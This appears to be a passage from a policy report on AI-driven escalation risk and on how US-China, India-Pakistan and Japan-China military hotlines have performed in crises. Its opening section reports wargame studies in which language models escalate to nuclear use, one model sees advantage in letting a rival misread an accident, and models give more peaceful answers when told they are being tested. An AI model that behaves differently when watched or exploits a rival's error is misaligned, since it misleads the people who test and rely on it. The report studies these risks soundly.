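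The instructions probably explain much of the rest. Payne's models had territory to win or lose, and some of their briefings encouraged risk-taking. One described a leader as unpredictable, and another said that the model's opportunity might not come again. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that two nuclear-armed AI players avoided war when they could set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players used nuclear weapons when the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that they cannot separate the game's effect from the model's. The peaceful result is not very reassuring, because a real headquarters would give its software objectives.

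Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after the first shot. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same models can behave very differently when their instructions change.

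Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that users can easily change the result. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But users could presumably make a model more aggressive with a similarly short instruction. The scores also depend on the weight given to each action. A nuclear strike counted as 60 points and a peace initiative as −2, so it took 30 peace initiatives to offset one strike.

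A model may also give more peaceful answers when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. It fell to about 7 when the prompt said that the models were being tested for alignment with human values, and the rating dropped for all 20. A government that uses an obvious test may therefore see more peaceful advice than its officers will get from the same model.

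These experiments don't show what a deployed military system would do, because the models played presidents and prime ministers, while real decision-support software has narrower tasks, its own data and people who check its work. Payne's study and the one by Jensen and colleagues also had no human players for comparison. The experiments do show that a model's advice on using force can depend heavily on details that a busy officer might not notice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. Officers could at least ask a question several times, which takes little effort.

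### The case that AI could calm a crisis

Many crises get worse because leaders know too little. If AI helps them see that a rival's troops are on a routine exercise, they have less reason to prepare for an attack. CSIS adds that wars are rare, so a program trained on past events should treat an extra surveillance flight as ordinary rather than as a sign of invasion. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. If software checks a warning in one minute instead of six, for example, the president gains five minutes.

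CSIS tested part of this argument in 2023. It put 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Only one of the two groups of players received intelligence on the rival's AI capabilities. The groups' first responses showed no statistically significant difference, and both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. CSIS sees this as evidence against the claim that AI is inherently escalatory.

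The game does not support so strong a conclusion. With 29 players, only a very large difference between the groups would have been statistically significant. The groups differed only in what they knew about the other side's AI. The players had no AI of their own, so the game did not test the effects of malfunctions or bad advice. The result is some evidence that worrying about a rival's AI doesn't make experienced people reckless.

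There is better evidence that machines can correct human error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Investigators found that fatigue contributed to the 2017 collisions of two American destroyers with merchant ships in Asian waters, which killed 17 sailors. On one of the destroyers, though, they also blamed a touch-screen steering system that the crew did not properly understand.

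Uncrewed systems may help limit escalation because no one dies when one is lost. The Forge, an Australian military education site, presents this argument along with the objections to it. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might well have decided otherwise if a pilot had died. But governments may also be more willing to send drones into dangerous places, and to shoot at them.

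AI will probably make some crises safer and others more dangerous. The benefits depend on whether the software works and whether officers know when to trust its output. Armed forces can test both in peacetime, though a real crisis may differ from anything they have tested.

### Which dangers a message could correct

If the two sides can reach each other and are willing to listen, a message helps most when the sender knows the facts about something the receiver has got wrong.

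| Danger | Could a message correct it? |
|---|---|
| An autonomous system acts without orders | Largely: the owner can admit the fault, stop the system and offer help |
| The other side takes a malfunction for an order | Yes, if it believes the explanation before it retaliates |
| Someone forges a message or video | Yes: the real leader can deny it |
| A cyber operation reaches nuclear networks | Partly: the attacker can explain its aim but cannot easily prove it |
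| An officer trusts a false report about the rival | Sometimes: the rival can contradict it, if the officer believes the rival over the software |
| Decisions come too fast | No, unless the two sides agree to slow down before the shooting starts |
| Software favours force | No: the fault lies in one side's own advice |

Even in the easier cases, the side that knows the truth must be willing to tell the other side. GPT-5.2 identified an advantage in letting its rival misread an accident, and a human leader might do the same.

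Automated systems could start and finish an exchange of fire before commanders can communicate. If the exchange lasts 90 seconds, a general who picks up the telephone after two minutes can only try to prevent the next one.

Biased advice from AI is even harder to deal with, because the commander who follows it doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. The software recommends an attack, and he finds its reasons convincing and gives the order. If the other side calls to ask whether the attack was a mistake, he will honestly say that it wasn't.

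## The military channels between Washington and Beijing and how they have performed

A military channel can help correct a dangerous mistake only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese armed forces have set up at least half a dozen channels since 1998, and they use most of them when relations are good. In crises, however, Chinese officials have several times declined to talk or not replied when American officers most wanted to reach them. One encouraging exception came in October 2020.

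### The channels

| Channel | Since | Who takes part | Purpose | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultative agreement | 1998 | An admiral or general at the annual meeting, specialists in working groups | Safety at sea and in the air | On schedule; special meetings if both sides agree |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Ministers and senior officers | Secure calls, above all in emergencies | A written request |
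| MoU on notifying major activities | 2014 | The two defence ministries, with a yearly review by colonels | News of strategy and policy, invitations to watch exercises | Either side volunteers information |
| MoU on safe encounters | 2014 | Crews of ships and aircraft | Rules of conduct when they meet | At each encounter, mostly by radio |
| Joint staff mechanism | 2017 | Three-star officers | Avoiding miscalculation | Scheduled talks and direct contact |
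| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | Defence officials and senior colonels | Discussing how to prevent and handle crises | On schedule, in theory yearly |
| Theatre commanders' calls | 2024 | The commanders of regional forces | Clearing up intentions in one region | By arrangement |
| Ministers' calls and meetings | Irregular | The two defence ministers | Anything | By arrangement |

Policy officials from the two ministries also meet in the yearly Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which oversee some of the other channels.

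Most of these arrangements are meetings. The oldest is the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), which the U.S. Department of Defense signed with China's defence ministry. The two sides take turns as host and agree on the agenda by consensus. Either can propose a special meeting about an incident, but the other must agree before it can take place. A side that cannot attend a meeting must say so in writing, and either can leave the agreement with three months' notice. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, says the agreement's flexible, non-binding structure has made frequent dialogue easier. The agreement is probably legally binding, since it uses "shall" throughout and has a clause on entry into force, but it commits the two ministries to so little that its legal status hardly matters.

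The Defense Telephone Link is the only one of these channels built for a sudden emergency. Officials had discussed it for years before President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). The two sides signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. Chinese defence officials said the line was for "instant contact" on major issues, especially in emergencies (Cao 2008, *Sino-US deal on military hotline inked*). In April, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, tested it with a short call to congratulate his Chinese counterpart on his promotion (Baker 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

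Arranging a call can take a day or more. The two ministries agreed on rules for calls in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). Normally the side that wants a call should propose it in writing 48 hours ahead, naming both speakers and giving a reason, and the other should answer within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the advance notice, and either side can offer a substitute if the person requested is unavailable. But the rules set no shorter deadline for answering in a crisis, so Beijing could take a full day to answer an urgent request from Washington and still be on time. The rules also expressly allow a refusal, and the whole mechanism is voluntary.

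The original annexes to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* cover briefings on white papers and speeches, and invitations to observe exercises. The host should send its invitation eight weeks ahead. Despite the memorandum's name, neither annex requires a side to announce a large manoeuvre, which the signatories of the Helsinki Final Act had agreed to do in 1975.

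The other memorandum of that year, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), builds on the international rules against collisions at sea and on a code for unplanned naval encounters that both navies helped write. Under it, crews should identify themselves by radio, keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks. A 2015 annex extended the rules to encounters between aircraft but gave no minimum distance in metres, so the two sides can dispute whether almost any pass was safe.

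General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Fang Fenghui, chief of China's joint staff, signed the agreement creating the joint staff mechanism in Beijing on 15 August 2017. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported that the mechanism would connect three-star officers in the two headquarters. Fang lost his post within weeks, and a Chinese military court later jailed him for life for corruption. Other officers held the first meeting in November 2017.

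### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at an air base on Hainan without permission, and Chinese soldiers detained its 24 crew members. Washington said the fighter had flown too close, while Beijing said the American aircraft had turned into it.

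After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, could not get senior Chinese officers to take his calls. He was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, and he knew those officers personally. By American accounts, about 12 hours passed before a Chinese diplomat saw him. Beijing released the American crew after 11 days, once Prueher had delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the US plane's landing without clearance.

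The Defense Telephone Link did not exist yet. The maritime agreement was already in place and was meant to prevent accidents like this collision between military aircraft over the sea, but it offered nothing that either side could use within hours. The two sides held a special meeting about the incident on Guam in September, more than five months later. Their third annual meeting followed in April 2002, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002), an American government information service. The agreement was more than four years old by then, so the "annual" meetings had not taken place every year.

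### A false alarm in October 2020

In the autumn of 2020, rumours spread that Trump was planning to attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* called them unfounded. On 28 and 29 October, American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of the crisis communications working group by video and agreed that they needed mechanisms for timely communication in a crisis (Lokmat Times, *US, China launch first crisis communications working group*, 2020).

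The next day, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence had convinced him the Chinese feared an attack, and that he had assured Li none was coming.

No crisis followed, but that doesn't show the call prevented one, because the PLA may never have meant to act on the rumours. Still, the conditions for the call were about as good as they can be. Milley knew the facts, Li had reason to worry about the false rumours, and Li took the call. It probably helped that nobody had died and that the public knew nothing about it, so Li could listen without losing face.

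Six weeks later the PLA stayed away from the year's maritime talks, which the two sides had agreed to hold by video. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) announced this in unusually blunt terms. The Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to force through their own agenda. The 1998 agreement requires consensus on the agenda, so either side can avoid a meeting by refusing to agree on one.

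### The suspension of 2022 and the balloon

Beijing halted calls between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, as South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* (2023) recounts. It announced this on 5 August, the day after the PLA began firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan, so the maritime safety meetings were cancelled when ships in the area were in more danger than usual.

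Beijing left the telephone link in place during the suspension, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, still met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia in November 2022. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed much of the United States. Washington said the balloon was for surveillance, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship, mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course.

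The Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei immediately after the shooting. China refused, although the call is often described as unanswered. Its defence ministry said publicly on 9 February that it had refused because the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. A written refusal within 24 hours would have complied with the 2015 rules, but neither side has said when the refusal came.

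The balloon was already in the sea, so the refusal did no obvious immediate harm. But it could have mattered over the next eight days, when American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. Biden later said these were most likely private or research balloons. With a working line, an American officer could have asked Beijing whether any of them were Chinese before a pilot fired, but would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

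In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, declined to hold a formal meeting with US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in Singapore. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted Washington to lift them first. The Pentagon complained in its reports on the Chinese military that Beijing had "denied, canceled or ignored" communications and meetings for much of two years, according to *China and US military leaders meet in Washington for defense talks*.

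*U.S.-China Crisis Communications in Dire Straits*, an event page from the US Institute of Peace, says that American efforts to set up crisis mechanisms have "a history of failure". That is fair for 2001 and 2023 but too harsh on the channels as a whole, since the October 2020 call went through and the routine meetings have so far resumed after every interruption.

### Two accounts of the same encounters

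In October 2023 the Pentagon reported that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 coercive or risky intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300.

The two governments often disagree about what happened in encounters between their military aircraft. The United States said that on 21 December 2022 a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet (6 metres) of the nose of an American surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, forcing the American pilot to take evasive action. The PLA said that the American aircraft had ignored warnings and suddenly changed course towards the fighter. Each side published video to support its account.

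The two governments also disagree about what is dangerous. The Pentagon counts passes that break the rules on safe flying, whereas Chinese officials object to American surveillance flights near China even when the pilots fly safely. A research group at Peking University counted about 1,000 flights by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2023. If that year was typical, comparing this figure with the Pentagon's count gives roughly one risky Chinese intercept for every eleven flights. The true rate is probably lower, because the Pentagon's count covered a wider area and more types of aircraft. Both counts can be right, but American readers will mostly see reckless Chinese pilots, while Chinese readers will see a foreign air force coming close to their coast about three times a day.

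The two militaries' public accounts of their maritime talks show the same disagreement. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) described an April meeting in Shanghai as aimed at reducing unsafe and unprofessional actions by the PLA's navy and air force. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), which gives the Chinese navy's account of a November round in Hawaii, contains no such accusation. It describes the two sides as meeting on the basis of "equality and respect" and reviewing typical encounters at sea and in the air.

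American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts of US aircraft after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. The maritime talks are unlikely to explain the drop, because they resumed only the following April, after the number had already fallen. More likely, Chinese leaders told their pilots to behave more carefully once they wanted a calmer relationship. If so, the intercepts and the talks both depended on the same political decision, and the talks did little to reduce the intercepts.

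### The slow return after Woodside

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume military talks. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General CQ Brown, spoke with his counterpart, General Liu Zhenli, in December 2023, and defence policy talks were held at the Pentagon in January 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force. The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April for the first time since December 2021, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported. Austin met the new defence minister, Dong Jun, at the end of May. They confirmed that theatre commanders would soon speak by telephone and that the crisis working group would meet by the end of the year, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

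The theatre commanders took longer to speak. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command and General Wu Yanan, who commanded the PLA's Southern Theater, talked by video on 9 September 2024. The conversation was short and took ten months to arrange, even though both presidents wanted it, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions*. CBS News reports that Paparo's predecessor had tried for three years without success. CBS describes the call as the first in several years, while The Maritime Executive and Chinese officials call it the first ever at that level. If it was the first ever, the theatre commanders' calls that Beijing cancelled in 2022 had never taken place.

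The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Paparo used the call to urge the PLA to reconsider its dangerous and coercive tactics. The Chinese readout mentioned only an in-depth exchange of views.

That November, Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference of defence ministers in Laos because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông takes this as a sign that lower-level channels can continue when senior ones stop. That is an advantage, though in 2022 Beijing stopped the lower-level talks too. Arms sales happen every year or so, and China's leaders may have thought the minister's refusal was enough this time.

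### The contacts of 2025

Military relations improved quickly in the second half of 2025, after a spring of very high tariffs. Hegseth and Dong spoke by video in September and met in Malaysia on 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan. After another conversation that Saturday night, Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels and said relations had "never been better", according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. Such channels had existed for years but had at times fallen out of use, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

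Hegseth's announcement did not immediately lead to any new mechanism, but the existing talks continued on schedule. Officers from both navies, with the US air force and coast guard, held the maritime talks in Honolulu on 18–20 November, as Heraldez (2025) reported in *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*. In mid-December Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official in charge of China policy, met Major General Ye Jiang in Washington for the 19th round of the defence policy talks. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), Smith repeated that the department wanted a wider range of contacts with the PLA to support strategic stability and calm crises.

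### The 2026 meetings and the unsigned memorandum

By July 2026 Smith was telling guests at the Chinese embassy that communication was "stronger than it has been in years" and that the Pentagon was repairing a channel that had once been broken. Robson (2026) reported the remarks in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes. At the same event the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement but listed four red lines that Washington should not challenge, including Taiwan. Beijing saw Pelosi's 2022 trip to Taiwan as crossing that line, and Xie did not suggest that the channels would survive another such visit.

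Smith's claim has some support. The maritime working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, where the two sides agreed that good communication helps frontline troops work more professionally, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. Later in the year, General Yang Zhibin met foreign officers, including Americans, at a conference of defence chiefs in Canada. Yang leads the Eastern Theater Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan, so he is arguably more important for the Americans to know than the southern commander who spoke with Paparo.

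During Xi's state visit in September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry listed this agreement after its eight numbered results, beside continued cooperation on finding the remains of missing American servicemen. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) used the word "sign", which suggests that the two sides had already discussed the document in some detail.

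The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, an obvious chance to finish the text. According to the Department of War's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), Cynthia Carras, a civilian official responsible for China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The department calls the group annual, but Beijing counted this as the fourth meeting, according to Global Times (2026), and the first was six years earlier, in October 2020.

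Neither account of the meeting mentions the memorandum. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that negotiators were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit, but that disagreements inside the American administration had slowed them. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, the delay came from Washington and not, as usual, from Beijing.

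No signing was announced at Shenzhen on 19 November. At the three-way meeting with Trump and Putin that day, Xi still called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The same article lists the year's main military contacts without mentioning a signed memorandum, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. A reporter asked China's defence ministry about possible upcoming visits by Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific, but the ministry did not confirm them. Either visit would be a natural occasion to sign.

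A new memorandum would be worth having if it shortened the current 24-hour deadline for each side to answer a request in a crisis. Merely repeating the two sides' wish to avoid miscalculation would add nothing to the 2014 and 2015 texts.

The maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The published agenda covered the current situation at sea and in the air, how the two sides had followed the 2014 rules on encounters, and ways to improve safety (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026). Officials also agreed on the agenda for 2027 but did not publish it.

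AI does not appear in either side's account of the crisis working group or in the Chinese navy's account of the maritime talks. Someone may still have raised it, since the 1998 agreement keeps the details of the maritime consultations confidential and "the current situation" could easily include drones. But if either government had persuaded the other to discuss military AI, it would have had good reason to announce it that month, when Bessent was publicly praising the two presidents' understanding on the subject.

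### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a telephone line between their directors general of military operations since 1971. In normal times, their staffs use it about once a week.

On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to explain the attack to his Pakistani counterpart, but that his counterpart had brusquely turned him down and told him to expect a severe response. The two countries then fought with aircraft, missiles and drones for more than three days.

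At 3.35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, telephoned Ghai. They agreed to stop all fighting on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held. The two men spoke again on 12 May to confirm it.

The equipment was the same on both days, but by 10 May both governments wanted to stop fighting. American diplomats had been urging them to, though India denies that anyone mediated. Once the governments had decided, the line was an excellent way to carry out the decision, because both officers could pass orders directly to the forces involved and their staffs already knew each other's voices and procedures. An American official who reached Senior Colonel Wang would have none of these advantages, because Wang works on foreign relations and commands no missiles or aircraft.

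### Japan and China, December 2025

Japan and China opened a hotline between their defence authorities in 2023, as part of a wider arrangement for avoiding clashes at sea and in the air. On 6 December 2025, Chinese fighters from the aircraft carrier Liaoning twice directed their radar at Japanese fighters southeast of Okinawa. By Japan's account, the first incident lasted about three minutes from 4.32 p.m., and the second continued intermittently for about half an hour from 6.37 p.m. A fighter can use its radar to search the sky or to aim a missile, and the other pilot cannot always tell which.

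Japanese media reported that officials in Tokyo tried the hotline and that the Chinese side did not respond. A month earlier, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so justify using Japanese forces, and Beijing was punishing Japan with travel warnings and trade restrictions. Beijing probably did not respond because a friendly call between defence officials would have eased that pressure.

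The ships, however, had been able to talk. Beijing released a recording in which a Chinese warship told a Japanese destroyer that the carrier's aircraft were about to train, and the destroyer acknowledged the message. Japan confirmed the exchange but said that the Chinese had left out the exact time and area. The message was routine, and the sailors could send it by ordinary radio without permission from Tokyo or Beijing. If it had included the time and area, the Japanese fighters might have kept a greater distance. Nobody fired, and the two governments argued at press conferences over the following week about whose pilots had behaved worse.

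## Why military channels do little about AI escalation

A military line has to do much more than carry routine messages between ships if it is to stop an escalation that AI has started or made worse. Six things have to go right:

1. Someone answers.
2. That person can hold forces back, or can quickly reach someone who can.
3. The caller knows what its own system did.
4. The receiver believes the caller.
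5. The exchange ends before the next move that nobody can take back.
6. Both sides have agreed which AI events the line is for.

It is easy for at least one of these six conditions to fail. If, for illustration, each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 53%. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a government that wants to end a crisis is more likely to answer, to give its officers some freedom and to accept an explanation. The odds are therefore better than these figures when both sides want calm, and much worse when one of them sees something to gain from the crisis.

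### Whether anyone answers

Beijing has withheld military contacts over Taiwan and American arms sales, and it refused a call about the balloon in 2023. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington and Beijing had announced a secure telephone link between their presidents a year earlier, but Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days, as *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts. During an incident in March 2009, a call to Beijing went unanswered, according to Kristen Gunness, an American analyst quoted in Fortune (2023). When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the American radio messages and then ignored them.

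There is a case for China's reluctance to use military crisis channels, though Americans often call it irresponsible. The title of Freeman and McFarland's article comes from the Chinese view that crisis lines are seatbelts for a driver who should slow down. American aircraft fly along China's coast nearly every day, while Chinese aircraft do not patrol off California. If each flight risks a collision and a diplomatic crisis, Washington has a reason to fly less, and safety rules and telephone links weaken that reason by reducing the risk. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, is quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* as saying that China's military "has never been interested in these channels" because it fears making provocative behaviour normal.

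Some Chinese scholars add that openness suits the stronger side. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot be as open as the Soviet Union was because, unlike the Soviet Union, it is not a military match for the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. This is reasonable for a country with far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, since American planners could use whatever China revealed about them.

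The two governments also disagree about what "strategic stability" means, although both endorsed a relationship based on it at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, explains that Washington usually means reducing risk between rivals, while Beijing also means respect for its core interests, above all over Taiwan. A Chinese official who sees American support for Taiwan as the real danger would think a hotline leaves that danger in place. Freeman and McFarland also find that Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a government gives up some of that advantage if it answers a hotline immediately.

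Washington also uses contact with China to send signals. RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* notes that Washington called off a visit to Beijing by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, because of the Chinese balloon. Since 2000, an American law has also limited what the Pentagon may show visiting Chinese officers.

The seatbelt argument is weakest for accidents. Washington decides whether to send a surveillance aircraft but not whether it malfunctions, so leaving malfunctions dangerous is a poor way to discourage the flights. China's navy also needs safety rules more than it did when it stayed near the coast, because its aircraft carriers now sail well past Okinawa.

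Beijing might answer if the danger were great enough. When it refused calls in 1999, 2001 and 2023, the damage was already done and China lost little by waiting. In October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an attack, General Li took General Milley's call. An article in War on the Rocks argues that party leaders avoid major escalation when they doubt they can control it, and that this is why they accepted crisis mechanisms with the United States. If so, the refusals are weaker evidence of how Beijing would act in a real war scare than they seem. But an AI accident that killed Chinese sailors would resemble the 1999 Belgrade bombing more than the rumours of 2020, because the call would come from the side that had killed them.

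Freeman and McFarland would add channels that are too low-profile to be worth cancelling. American and Chinese diplomats held regular talks from the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other, and continued them through several crises. Retired officers can also help. In 2020, unofficial contacts passed Chinese fears on to the Pentagon, which is partly why Milley knew he had reason to call.

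### Whether the person who answers can do anything

Senior PLA officers may not speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until party leaders approve what they will say, according to Pacific Forum (2022). Junior officials have even less freedom, since talking to Americans on their own initiative could expose them to charges of foreign influence.

Dong Jun, China's defence minister, held 43 of the PLA's 53 senior-level meetings with foreign militaries in 2025, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026). But his ministry has no authority over combat forces. The Central Military Commission commands them, and he is not a member. Reuters reports in *Fall of top Chinese general stirs US uncertainty about China’s military* (2026) that American officials have therefore long valued contact with the commission's vice-chairmen.

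Xi has since removed nearly all of the commission's generals. The party expelled one vice-chairman, He Weidong, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Zhang, Xi's second-in-command, had met Jake Sullivan in Beijing in August 2024, and Liu had spoken to CQ Brown when military talks resumed in December 2023. China formally removed both men on 28 August, leaving Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). That member, Zhang Shengmin, runs the military's internal discipline and joined the Politburo, the party's top governing body, in October (NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026)).

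Officers under investigation are usually barred from travelling abroad or meeting foreigners. Saunders and King blame the PLA purges for most of the fall in senior meetings from 86 in 2024 to 53 in 2025. Below the top leadership, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found new generals in charge of key commands but acting or unconfirmed officers in many other senior posts. An acting commander who agreed to hold fire at an American's request would be risking his career at the least.

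American officers take risks too. Trump later said that Milley's calls to Li amounted to treason.

The effect of the purges can be overstated. David Stilwell, a retired American general and diplomat, told Reuters that meetings with the commission's generals were typically perfunctory. Xi made the important decisions before the purges and still does, and he may decide faster with fewer people around him. Washington has a link to his office, but presidents do not call each other about every minor incident, such as the loss of a drone, and Xi can only act on what his subordinates tell him. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who knew Zhang Youxia, worries that those who remain will tell Xi what he wants to hear.

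Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that autocratic leaders who distrust their soldiers may come to prefer machines, because a few loyal people can run many of them from one place. The purges could then give Beijing a reason to automate more of its forces while it has fewer generals for the Americans to call.

A partial remedy is to require less of the person who answers. Christian Ruhl, in his study of hotlines, suggests a text line that would let a duty officer acknowledge a message without formally replying. The officer wouldn't have to decide anything, and his superiors would have the facts in writing. Freeman and McFarland also want Washington to appoint a nonpartisan coordinator for China who would stay on when administrations change. That would help with American turnover, but Chinese turnover is the bigger problem now.

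### Whether the caller knows what happened

After the Belgrade bombing, Washington took nearly six weeks to send a diplomat to Beijing with a full explanation. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it at the wrong address, partly because of outdated maps. The error involved a few analysts and some databases that investigators could read.

The mistakes of a model trained on millions of images are harder to explain. Its engineers can replay the images it received, but they may not be able to say why it mistook a fishing boat for an attack craft. The crew may also not know what the system was supposed to do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their automated systems. They also describe cases in which nothing malfunctions. A drone can follow its programming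 exactly and still do something no commander would have wanted a pilot to do. If Chinese officials then ask whether it was an accident, their American counterparts might struggle to answer, even if they want to be honest.

Even an officer who knows why the software fired may have to keep the reason secret, because explaining it might reveal how the software picks its targets, and therefore how to fool it.

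But a first message can be useful without explaining the cause. To say "We did not order this, and we have told our other boats to stop", the caller only needs to know his own orders and still control the boats. If an enemy or a storm has cut the radio link, the second half may be untrue, and he should leave it out.

The better explanation can follow if armed forces prepare for it. In January 2023 OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and more than twenty co-authors then published a report, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised. The participants considered six measures:

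- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of what a model can and cannot do
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content
- joint exercises and attempts to make models misbehave
- sharing test data and methods

Incident records and descriptions of a model's limits would help a caller work out what had gone wrong, and tracing where content came from would help identify forged orders. But the report is mainly about general-purpose models, which companies can publish a good deal about, whereas a navy is unlikely to publish the failure rate of its targeting software. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that it could describe its testing process without the results, but they warn that a rival that learns to test well will also build more effective weapons.

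### Whether the other side believes it

The United States apologised for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and paid $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six more. Beijing still rejected the explanation that a map error had caused the strike. From its point of view, the most advanced air force in the world had hit a marked embassy with precision weapons.

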